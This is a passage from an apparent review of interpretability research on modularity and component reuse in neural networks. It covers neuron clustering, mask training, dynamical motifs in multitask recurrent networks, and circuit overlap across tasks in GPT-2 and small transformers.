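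Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared eight measures of similarity between neurons in 249 small networks that classify digits. Four measures were "upstream" (for example, whether two neurons' activity rises and falls together across images) and four were "downstream" (for example, whether changing the neurons affects the outputs in similar ways). The upstream groupings mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but there was little agreement between the two families. This gap was already present in untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Downstream measures are therefore more relevant to deleting a function, and upstream measures to finding out what information a layer holds.

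Lange and colleagues attribute the effect of dropout to redundancy. In their experiments, dropout raised the modularity score more than any other setting they tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. They had expected it to make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. But neurons within each cluster had become near copies of one another, presumably so that the network could still work when training switched some of them off. If the same thing happened in the networks of Filan and colleagues, redundancy may explain much of the score of their most clusterable networks, and we should be cautious about treating a low n-cut as evidence of separate functions.

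### Communities of heads and neurons in language models

Work from 2026 applies the same idea to language models and tests the resulting groups by ablation. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, builds a graph from the weights alone. Attention heads communicate through the residual stream, so the strength of an edge measures how well the directions one head writes to match the directions a later head reads from:

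C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the writing head's output matrix, R is the reading head's input matrix, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections were outliers among connections of the same type. A standard community-detection algorithm divided the resulting graph into five groups.

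One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. To test the group, Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage, while doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the clustering had grouped them with other heads that matter for copying, although ablating those other heads one at a time does almost nothing.

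This is the best evidence so far that the arrangement of the weights reflects function, but Wang ablated only this group, because it was the one whose function was already known. The group also contains about a fifth of the model's heads, including two of the three "name movers" that supply "Mary" in the store example, so it is larger than the circuit for a single task and may contain several smaller units.

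In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by how often the model used them together. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer were most influential. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance, then searched the graph for communities of up to 128 neurons.

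A community passes the test on a new prompt if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes the prediction very little. The layers must also matter to the prediction, because otherwise the test would be trivial to pass. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. On 3.3% of prompts, a single community passed in at least twelve layers at once.

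Many of these communities have simple functions. A language model categorized 42% of them under common phrases, 20% under suppressing particular tokens, and less than 4% under retrieval and computation. Most prompts had no community that passed. Shilov and colleagues note that the search could have missed some, since it covers only the last position in the prompt and depends on the text it starts from.

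### A part that belongs to two groups

All these algorithms put each neuron or head in exactly one group. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, call this a hard division and contrast it with a soft division, in which modules can overlap. A hard division can't show that a part belongs to several modules. Shilov and colleagues say that their hard division can separate neurons that work together or assign a shared neuron to only one of its groups. They partly avoid this by pooling communities from six runs at different levels of detail.

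The four-part example shows how arbitrary the choice can be. If the parts are nodes and the cosine similarities of their ablation scores are edge strengths, the edge between a and b is 1, c has an edge of 0.87 to every other part, and d has edges of 0.5 to a and b. The n-cut is 1.19 for {a, b} and {c, d}, and 1.25 for {a, b, c} and {d}. The method would therefore put c with d, but only because leaving d on its own adds 1 to the n-cut.

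We can instead let c belong to two units by factoring the table of ablation scores, which means writing it as the product of two smaller tables. One records how much each part contributes to each unit:

| Part | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

The other records how much each task uses each unit:

| Unit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
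| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A part's score on a task is its contribution to each unit times the task's use of that unit, summed over the units. For c on task 2 this gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which matches the measured score. Unit 1 is {a, b, c}, which tasks 1 and 2 use, and unit 2 is {c, d}, which tasks 2 and 3 use. Part c is a full member of both. The score that Lange and colleagues use also allows partial membership, but a neuron's shares must add up to 1, so c could at most be half in each.

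With two units and no negative numbers, this is the only solution, apart from rescaling or renaming the units. Any unit's profile across the three tasks must have the form (x, x + y, y), because every row of the original table does. Since neither x nor y can be negative, every possible profile is a nonnegative mix of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Parts a and d have exactly these profiles, and no other pair of units could reproduce both.

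The argument requires tasks that use only one unit and parts that belong to only one unit. Suppose the scores were (2, 3, 1) for a and b, (1, 2, 1) for c, and (1, 3, 2) for d. The old profiles (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) still reproduce this table, but every part now belongs to both units. The profiles (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2) also reproduce it, and with them c is the only shared part and every task uses both units. We can't determine from the scores which account is right. This ambiguity could be common in real networks, where most parts might affect most tasks at least a little.

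We also choose the number of units. The original table factors perfectly into three units that share no parts, {a, b}, {c} and {d}, and on this reading c does a single job. We get two overlapping units only if we prefer fewer units.

Finally, factoring assumes that contributions add. Suppose that c contains both mechanisms, but a loss of 1 means that the model fails the task completely. Ablating c would then produce a loss of 1 on task 2 rather than 2, and its scores would be (1, 1, 1). No two units reproduce that table exactly, so we would have to add a third, although the network has only two.

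### What clustering cannot show without intervention

Clustering a network's weights shows which parts could influence one another, but Wang notes that they may do so only weakly on the inputs we care about. Correlated activity is no better evidence that parts work together, because two neurons can respond to the same thing while the model's output depends on only one of them. We need ablations to find out whether a group matters. The four-part table already consists of ablations, but it shows the effect of removing one part at a time, which can miss a unit altogether.

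For example, one community that Shilov and colleagues found consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then tried every subset of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. In a table of single ablations, all six would have scores near zero, so no factorisation of the table could recover the unit.

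The clustering also doesn't show how a community works inside. The community of six neurons has plenty of spare capacity. Its strongest neuron brings the divergence down to 0.68 on its own, but two of the others can replace it. Another community found by the same algorithm, which copies names from earlier in the text, depends on a single neuron, and removing that neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

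Clustering is useful because it suggests which sets of parts are worth ablating together, and nobody could try every combination in a whole model. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of six neurons, but Wang's group of 30 heads has about a billion subsets.

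## Experiments on small networks trained on known tasks

Wang could test a group of heads in GPT-2 Small because researchers already knew which heads continue repeated sequences. When we train a small network on tasks we designed, we start with this kind of knowledge. For example, if two tasks both require addition, one adder could serve both, and we can check whether a method finds one adder or two.

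Knowing the tasks doesn't show how the network solves them, though. If a method finds two adders, the network may have learned addition twice, or the method may have missed that the two are one shared component. It therefore helps to test the method again on a network where the experimenter has built in the sharing by hand. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they train models to reproduce recordings of brain activity. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart et al., 2025) cites work in which models reproduced the activity almost perfectly but got the rules that generate it wrong. The paper recommends trying such models first on simulated networks whose workings we can inspect.

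### Training a mask for each function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for the set of weights that a trained network needs for one function. They use weights instead of neurons because a neuron can be little more than a wire, which two functions use through entirely different weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
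2. Give each weight an adjustable number l, and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9.
3. Train these numbers on one task, with a penalty that pushes all of them down, so that a weight survives only if the task needs it.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

The difficulty is in step 3, because a choice between keeping and deleting a weight has no useful gradient. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and compute a smooth quantity:

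s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The network keeps the weight if s is above 0.5 and deletes it otherwise, but the training algorithm computes the gradient as if the weight had been multiplied by s. The noise term makes the probability of keeping the weight exactly σ(l), because s is above 0.5 when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ, which happens with probability 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1) = σ(l).

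The mask has to be binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep unused weights and exaggerate the overlap between functions, and if it is too strong, they lose weights that the function needs. To choose the penalty, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on all the tasks together, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, and then reduce it slightly.

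### Two adders where one would do

These experiments test for two properties we might expect of a modular network. It should use different weights for different functions (specialisation), and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse).

One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input told the network which one to perform. The masks, which pick out the weights needed for each operation, overlapped most in the first and last layers. With only the weights in the addition mask, a feedforward network added perfectly but never multiplied correctly.

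Deleting the weights in a mask separated the two tasks less cleanly. Without the addition weights, the same network got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right. Without the multiplication weights, it got 17% of multiplications and 20% of additions right. The second deletion was larger, since multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, but the networks had clearly only partly specialised.

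To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. They tried a feedforward network, which received one pair of numbers at a time, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. The table shows accuracy after they deleted the weights in one mask, where random guessing would give 1%.

| Network | Deleted mask | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
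|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d | 99% | 3% |

This is a strong double dissociation, but both tasks are addition. A double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of one function as well as two different functions. If we didn't know the tasks, we might easily give the two sets of weights different names.

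The method can detect sharing when it exists. Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so that the hidden layers could no longer distinguish the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

The two masks have to differ in the first and last layers, where the sums use separate neurons, so deleting weights there might exaggerate the separation. Csordás and colleagues repeated the deletions in the hidden layers alone, keeping the outer-layer weights that the whole task needs. After losing the hidden weights for a + b, the feedforward network still scored only 7% on that sum, and 62% on c + d.

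But when they left the outer layers intact, deleting the same hidden weights had little effect, and accuracy was around 90% on both sums. The network seems to contain spare subnetworks that can also add if they keep their connections to the inputs and outputs. Each mask had therefore identified one of several sets of weights that were sufficient for the task. Csordás and colleagues don't know why the network behaves this way.

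They also checked whether deleting weights had created a function that wasn't in the original network. This can happen, since earlier work had obtained useful networks by masking random, untrained weights. They masked only the early or only the late layers and left the others whole. If masking had changed the computation, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer work together. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The one exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, and a smaller version of it had no such problem. Spare pathways may also explain this failure.

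Redundancy didn't always make the masks inconsistent. In networks that classify photographs, two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes had an average Jaccard overlap of 93%. However, those networks were trained without dropout, and Csordás and colleagues expect dropout to produce more interchangeable sets of weights.

They suggest that networks learn two adders because routing is hard. To use a single adder for both sums, a network would have to bring each pair of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each result to the right output. Ordinary weights have to do this routing and the arithmetic at once, so learning addition a second time may be easier.

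A network with spare capacity can duplicate components instead of reusing them. In another experiment, they trained a network on 11 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with its pixels scrambled differently. Relearning the first layer is enough to undo the scrambling, so all the later layers could be reused. They froze the weights that each version needed before training the next. While there were enough free weights, a new version shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones, and sharing rose only as the free weights ran out. When a small network reuses components, the reason can therefore be that it has no room for a second copy.

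Masks also revealed functions that clustering might have missed. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, which removed the weights that only the tenth class needed. They kept the connections to the tenth output, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy fell by 40% to 60% on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found no such specificity when they ablated weight-based clusters, but clustering isn't designed to find class-specific weights, as this mask training is.

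### Many tasks in one recurrent network

In the double-addition experiment, each sum had its own inputs and outputs. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues studied almost the opposite arrangement in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. They trained a single recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, on 20 tasks similar to the ones neuroscientists give animals. Some tasks require the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Others require it to respond in the opposite direction, wait before responding, or compare two stimuli.

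To see which neurons take part in a task, Yang and colleagues measured task variance. For neuron i and task A, TVᵢ(A) is the variance of the neuron's activity across stimuli, averaged over the trial. A neuron that behaves the same way whatever the stimulus has a task variance of zero, even if it is very active. To compare two tasks, we can use the fractional task variance:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B))

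The ratio is 1 if the neuron varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A neuron with variances of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8. The ratio ignores the overall size of the variance, so a neuron with variances of 0.009 and 0.001 gets the same score, although the second neuron may matter much less.

Neurons with similar task variances across the set of tasks formed clusters. Task variance measures only activity, so Yang and colleagues also silenced entire clusters. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) recount in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that silencing a cluster could impair all the tasks that involve a particular computation without affecting the others. A cluster therefore corresponded to a computation that several tasks need, such as holding a direction in memory, rather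 than to a single task.

The clusters depend on the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activity. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks in each of 48 configurations. When the activation function allowed only positive activity, each neuron's activity varied in relatively few parts of the tasks. With tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, both this sparse pattern and the clusters of neurons that Yang's method can find disappeared, but the tasks still resembled one another in much the same way.

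Driscoll and colleagues explain this by supposing that computations that would interfere with each other need patterns of activity at right angles, meaning that the products of the two patterns, taken neuron by neuron, sum to zero. If activity cannot be negative, the sum is zero only when no neuron is active in both patterns, so the computations must use different neurons. Tanh allows negative activity, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be at right angles even though each uses both neurons. A tanh network can therefore be just as modular without dividing its computations among separate groups of neurons, and a 2026 reanalysis of Yang's tasks looks for subspaces instead of such groups.

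### A ring that several tasks use

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know what the clusters do. They trained networks on 15 tasks similar to Yang's. Leaving out noise, the activity h of such a network changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + V u + b)

Here u is the input, W holds the connections between the neurons, V holds the connections from the inputs, b is a constant, and τ sets the speed. σ is now the activation function, which is a smooth version of ReLU in most of their networks. Part of u is a "rule" input that specifies which task the network should perform.

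A fixed point is a state in which the right-hand side is zero, so the activity stays constant while the input is constant. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable and can hold a memory. The input appears in the equation, so changing it can move or destroy fixed points even when the weights stay the same. The input was constant within each period of a trial (for example, while the stimulus was on or while the network had to remember it), so each period has its own set of fixed points.

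In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction, stores it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. Driscoll and colleagues found that the direction is stored in a ring attractor, a ring of fixed points to which the activity returns if a disturbance pushes it off. The activity can rest anywhere along the ring, so each position can stand for a different direction. During the memory period, the ring lies in dimensions of activity that have no effect on the output neurons. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that do affect them, and the network responds.

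MemoryAnti is the same task, except that the network has to respond in the opposite direction. To find out whether the two tasks use the same ring in a network trained on both, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task to the other in small steps:

u = (1 − α) u_Anti + α u_Pro, with α going from 0 to 1

The ring moved smoothly and never broke up, which suggests that it is the same ring in both tasks. The tasks diverge earlier, while the stimulus is on, when an unstable fixed point pushes their activity in different directions. The network reverses the stimulus direction for MemoryAnti before storing it, so one ring can serve both tasks.

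They call the ring a dynamical motif, meaning a pattern in how activity changes that performs a particular computation. Among the 15 tasks, several that require remembering a continuous direction shared a ring. Two tasks that only require remembering which of two categories a stimulus belonged to shared a pair of fixed points, one for each category. A few tasks, such as deciding whether two stimuli match and responding immediately, had at least one period with dynamics unlike those of any other task.

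The motifs explain the effects of silencing clusters. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the activity still reached almost the right state while the stimulus was on, but afterwards the ring barely rotated towards the output. Silencing another cluster disrupted tasks that require the opposite response but hardly changed the fixed points in MemoryPro.

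They also tested whether networks can reuse motifs in new tasks. They trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by adjusting only a new rule input, which has one number per neuron. Networks that had already learned DelayAnti, which requires the opposite response, and MemoryPro, which requires memory, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, neither of which requires the opposite response, were much slower. These networks had to form a new motif for the opposite response but still reused the old ring for memory. Networks with no earlier training were also much slower or failed.

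The functional unit here is a pattern of dynamics, not a set of neurons. The ring changes position as the input changes, and tanh networks share rings without having corresponding clusters of neurons. In networks with positive activity, a cluster of neurons implements the motif, but clusters and motifs don't match exactly. Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two adjacent clusters together to remove some motifs, and they acknowledge that their threshold for separating clusters is arbitrary. Defining a unit by its dynamics is close to Anderson's idea of a circuit's working, and it lets us say that two networks contain the same unit even if none of their neurons match.

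We also need a test for whether two motifs are the same. Following a fixed point while changing the input from one task's to another's is a reasonable test, although the intermediate inputs never occurred in training. A smooth path is stronger evidence that the motifs are the same than a disappearance or jump is that they differ, because another route between the two inputs might still connect them smoothly, and nobody can check every route. Similarity between tasks also varied continuously, so some pairs are hard to classify as sharing a motif or not.

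The networks of Driscoll and colleagues reused computations readily, while those of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. This is probably because the tasks in the first study all used the same stimulus inputs and output neurons, whereas each of the two additions had its own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues likewise concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. But shared inputs and outputs aren't enough, because Driscoll and colleagues found no common motif between DelayAnti and ReactPro, a task that requires an immediate response towards the stimulus. Limited capacity doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since Driscoll and colleagues still found shared motifs in noiseless networks nearly ten times as large.

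### Identical activity with different routing

Task variance and the paths that activity takes tell us where a network goes, but not how one part of it influences another. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, illustrates the gap with two tiny recurrent networks. Each has two neurons, x and y, which change at every step as follows:

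- Network 1: x becomes ax + cy, and y becomes by.
- Network 2: x becomes ax, and y becomes by.

Let a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, and start both networks at x = 1 and y = 0. In both, y stays at 0 and x goes through 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. The networks also have the same eigenvalues, 0.8 and 0.5, which determine how quickly disturbances grow or fade. But if we raise y by 1 at the start, x in network 1 is higher by 0.6 after one step, 0.78 after two and 0.774 after three. In network 2, this has no effect on x. Ablating y would not reveal this difference either, because y is already zero.

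The Green's operator is a table of all such effects. For a small disturbance at time s, its effect at a later time t is

P(t, s) = J(t − 1) J(t − 2) … J(s)

where each J is the matrix of slopes that shows how the activity at one step depends on the activity at the step before. The table would be huge for a real network, but Hazelden can compute useful summaries of it without writing it out. Two tasks count as similar if disturbances have similar effects in both.

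Hazelden applied this to a network of 256 neurons trained on Driscoll's 15 tasks. He tested how well several similarity measures identify the pairs of task periods that should be related, given what was already known about the motifs. The score is the probability that a related pair gets a higher similarity than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure of similarity | Score |
|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
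| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of activity | 0.852 |
| Strength of local amplification | 0.785 |

The operator does well, but task variance, an older and simpler measure, does slightly better. The operator still scored 0.812 when Hazelden shuffled the labels but preserved the type of period. Much of its success therefore comes from matching stimulus periods with each other and memory periods with each other. The results also varied between networks. Hazelden claims only that the operator usefully complements measures of activity.

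The operator is more informative about timing. After training, effects over long intervals made up 35% of its total strength in MemoryPro, compared with 2% in ReactPro. Before training, the figure was about 0.05% in both. The network had learned to carry influence across the delay mainly where the task required it. However, the operator describes small disturbances, so it may not predict the effect of silencing a whole cluster.

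### Sparse training and the recombination of functions

Training can be designed to encourage modules, though it was not for these networks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to a pair of seven-digit binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The network kept the last seven binary digits of each result and had separate output neurons for each rule. During training, they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which drives many weights to almost zero.

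They then silenced each of the network's 194,700 weights in turn and measured the squared change in the output for each rule. For each rule and each layer of connections, they selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was negligible. Finally, they kept only the selected weights and tested the reduced network on all five rules.

The reduced networks mostly preserved their own rule and did worse on the others. The same held for logical rules, for arithmetic on images of digits, and for a very small transformer. Weights in early layers tended to matter to many rules, and those in later layers to fewer. This is roughly what we'd expect if the rules use the same inputs but have separate outputs. The accuracy figures count individual binary digits, and a network that guesses would get about half right, so a reduced network can seem to retain much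 of a rule it has lost.

To measure specialisation, Shi and colleagues calculate what share pᵣ of a weight's total effect falls on each rule r:

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. The overall score is an average over all the selected weights, in which those with larger effects count more.

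Without the penalty, the median scores in the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28, so a typical weight was about as specialised as one that serves two or three rules equally. The selected sets of weights were large and diffuse, and they didn't fully preserve their own rules. With a strong penalty, the score in the third layer rose to 0.88, and the sets became much smaller and performed nearly as well as the full network. The first layer remained much less specialised. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks weights but removes fewer of them, gave larger and less specialised sets. The clear modules in this experiment therefore depended on how the network was trained, and we shouldn't expect equally clear ones in networks trained without such a penalty.

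Shi and colleagues combined the extracted functions to compute a(a + b) by feeding the output of the reduced network for addition into the one for multiplication, without further training. They also computed it as a² + ab, using the networks for squaring, multiplication and addition. With strong penalties, both versions were at least as accurate as the full network on this rule, although the full network got as few as 78% of the digits right in some runs.

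This shows that the extracted functions work on one another's outputs, but not that the original network computes a(a + b) by reusing its own addition and multiplication. Shi and colleagues converted each intermediate result into binary digits and fed them to the next network, so they themselves did the routing that Csordás and colleagues think is hard for networks to learn. The original network could have learned a(a + b) as a separate function and still passed this test.

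### Applying these results to larger models

Some of the methods should be usable in larger models. Training a mask needs only gradients, which are available for any network trained in the usual way. Silencing every weight separately is impractical with billions of weights, but Shi and colleagues got similar results with a gradient-based estimate that needs less computation. They compared the two in small networks, however, and gradient estimates of patching effects can be poor in language models. They also acknowledge that testing one weight at a time can miss redundant pathways.

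Fixed-point analysis is harder to transfer to transformers because it requires a network that applies the same weights repeatedly while its input stays constant, and a typical transformer has different weights in each layer. The Green's operator doesn't have this restriction. Hazelden also defines it for ordinary layered networks, where it adds up the effects along every path between two points, but his experiments cover only recurrent networks.

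The results on reuse give reasons to expect both sharing and duplication in language models. The blocks of a transformer all communicate through the residual stream, which should favour sharing if common inputs and outputs encourage it. But Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer can use one multiplier twice only if both multiplications can happen in the same layer. In a single pass, it could use the same multiplier for both products in ab + cd, but abc would require a second multiplier in a later layer because the second multiplication depends on the result of the first. They also found evidence against reuse in small transformers. When they kept only the weights needed for easy problems in arithmetic or algebra, accuracy on harder problems of the same kind fell, although the same rules apply to both.

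Language models may also not have modules as clear as those in these experiments. Shi and colleagues chose the rules, basic operations and separate outputs in advance, and they leave open whether their method would find comparable sets of weights where tasks are implicit or a part's role depends on context. Researchers studying a language model have to choose the tasks themselves, and they usually don't know beforehand which ones share a computation.

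## Comparing the circuits of different tasks in language models

Researchers can look for computations that tasks share by finding a circuit for each task and comparing the circuits. When two circuits have a lot in common, researchers often say that the model reuses its components. They may mean that both tasks use the same components, that a component performs the same operation in both tasks, or that the circuit for one task can also perform the other. Any of these claims can be true when the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

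### Three meanings of reuse

Measures of overlap show whether two tasks use the same parts. The most common is Jaccard overlap, which is always low when one circuit is much larger than the other. If a circuit of 10 parts lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.1, so some researchers also report the percentage of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains, here 100%. Both numbers depend on how important a part must be to count as part of the circuit, and neither shows what the shared parts do.

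To show that a part performs the same operation in two tasks, we have to examine its inputs and outputs and intervene on it. Suppose an attention head seems to copy a name in one task and a colour in another. If it does copy in both, making it attend to a different word should raise that word's score in each task. Circuits that share no parts can also perform the same operation, if a different head does the copying in each.

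Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit can perform another task. We run the model on task 2, ablate everything outside the circuit for task 1, and measure how much of the full model's performance on task 2 remains. Unlike Jaccard overlap, the result can depend on which circuit we test on which task. In the four-part example, the circuit for task 2 was {a, b, c, d} and the circuit for task 3 was {c, d}, so their Jaccard overlap was 1/2. The circuit for task 2 contains every part needed for task 3, but the circuit for task 3 would recover only 3/5 of the performance on task 2, assuming the parts' contributions add. Neither result shows whether c does the same job in both tasks.

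In a real network, a circuit may share nearly all its parts with another task's circuit and still fail at that task because it lacks one essential part. It may also share few parts and still succeed, if the network can perform the task in several ways.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made the first detailed comparison, using two tasks. One was indirect object identification, as in the earlier example about John, Mary and the store. After a sentence about Matthew and Robert having fun at school, the model has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other task, coloured objects, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should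 be a colour.

They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one part's influence on chosen later parts while blocking its other effects. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards. They traced only the connections between attention heads, so the comparison mostly leaves out the MLP blocks. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy:

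| Heads | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that "Robert" is repeated | Detect that "pencil" is repeated |
| Inhibition heads | Turn the mover heads' attention away from "Robert" | Active, but no help |
| Content gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Pass on which object the question is about |
| Mover heads | Copy "Matthew" | Copy "blue" |
| Negative mover head | Lowers the score of "Robert" | Nearly inactive |

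The two circuits contained 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the names circuit, and three content gatherer heads were only in the colours circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

The mover heads' outputs are evidence that they perform the same operation. The more one of these heads attends to a word, the more it raises that word's score, whether the word is a name or a colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random.

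Even without this interference, GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colours right. It always named one of the three colours in the list, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads could have suppressed the wrong colours, but they spread their attention over all three. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, as they would attend to "Robert" in the names task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

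This increase is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. That change alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit. The inhibition and mover heads can therefore work together on colours as well as names, although the unmodified model doesn't use them effectively for colours.

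Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks. In one, the model is given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and has to complete it with a later year. Only three of the 18 parts in this circuit also belonged to the names circuit, and four to the colours circuit. The circuit for the other task, naming a country's capital, shared four of its seven mover heads with both the names and colours circuits, but relied heavily on MLP blocks for the earlier steps. The same final step can thus follow quite different processing, which a single figure for overlap doesn't show.

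Overlap also fell in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the names task were also in the top ten for colours, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Merullo and colleagues found that four of the top names heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colours task, and one acted as a negative mover head. No overlap between the top-ten lists therefore doesn't rule out shared parts or operations, because a head can do the same thing in both tasks but matter much more in one.

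### Circuits for editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) chose tasks that are related by design. They trained a small transformer of about 58 million weights on ten operations for editing strings of symbols. Given ABCD, "copy" returns ABCD, "repeat" returns ABCDABCD, "reverse" returns DCBA, and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols to give DBCA. "Echo" repeats only the last symbol, giving ABCDD. Other operations join two strings or delete one of them.

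They found each circuit by training a mask, as Csordás and colleagues did, but they masked neuron activations instead of weights and trained the mask to reproduce the full model's output. They fixed activations outside the mask at their averages for the task. The method recovered every relevant neuron in four test networks whose circuits were known. In the trained model, the circuits contained from 13% of the activations for copying to 39% for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings first.

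The table shows how often four of these circuits produced exactly the right string on each task:

| Circuit | Copy | Repeat | Reverse | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 21% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 27% | 94% |

The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, but the copy circuit could not repeat. This is perhaps unsurprising, since repeating a string includes copying it once and then starting again. The overlap between the two circuits did not reflect this relationship. Among pairs of one-string operations, copy and repeat tied for the lowest Jaccard overlap, at 0.27, although the repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time. Reverse and swap had the highest, at 0.42, yet the reverse circuit swapped correctly only 1% of the time.

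Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others. That seems too strong, as the other circuits contain only about 42% to 57% of it. The repeat circuit contains the least, about 42%, and still copies well, so it must copy without much of what the copy circuit uses. The model may have several sets of neurons that can support copying, and the mask for each task may keep a different set.

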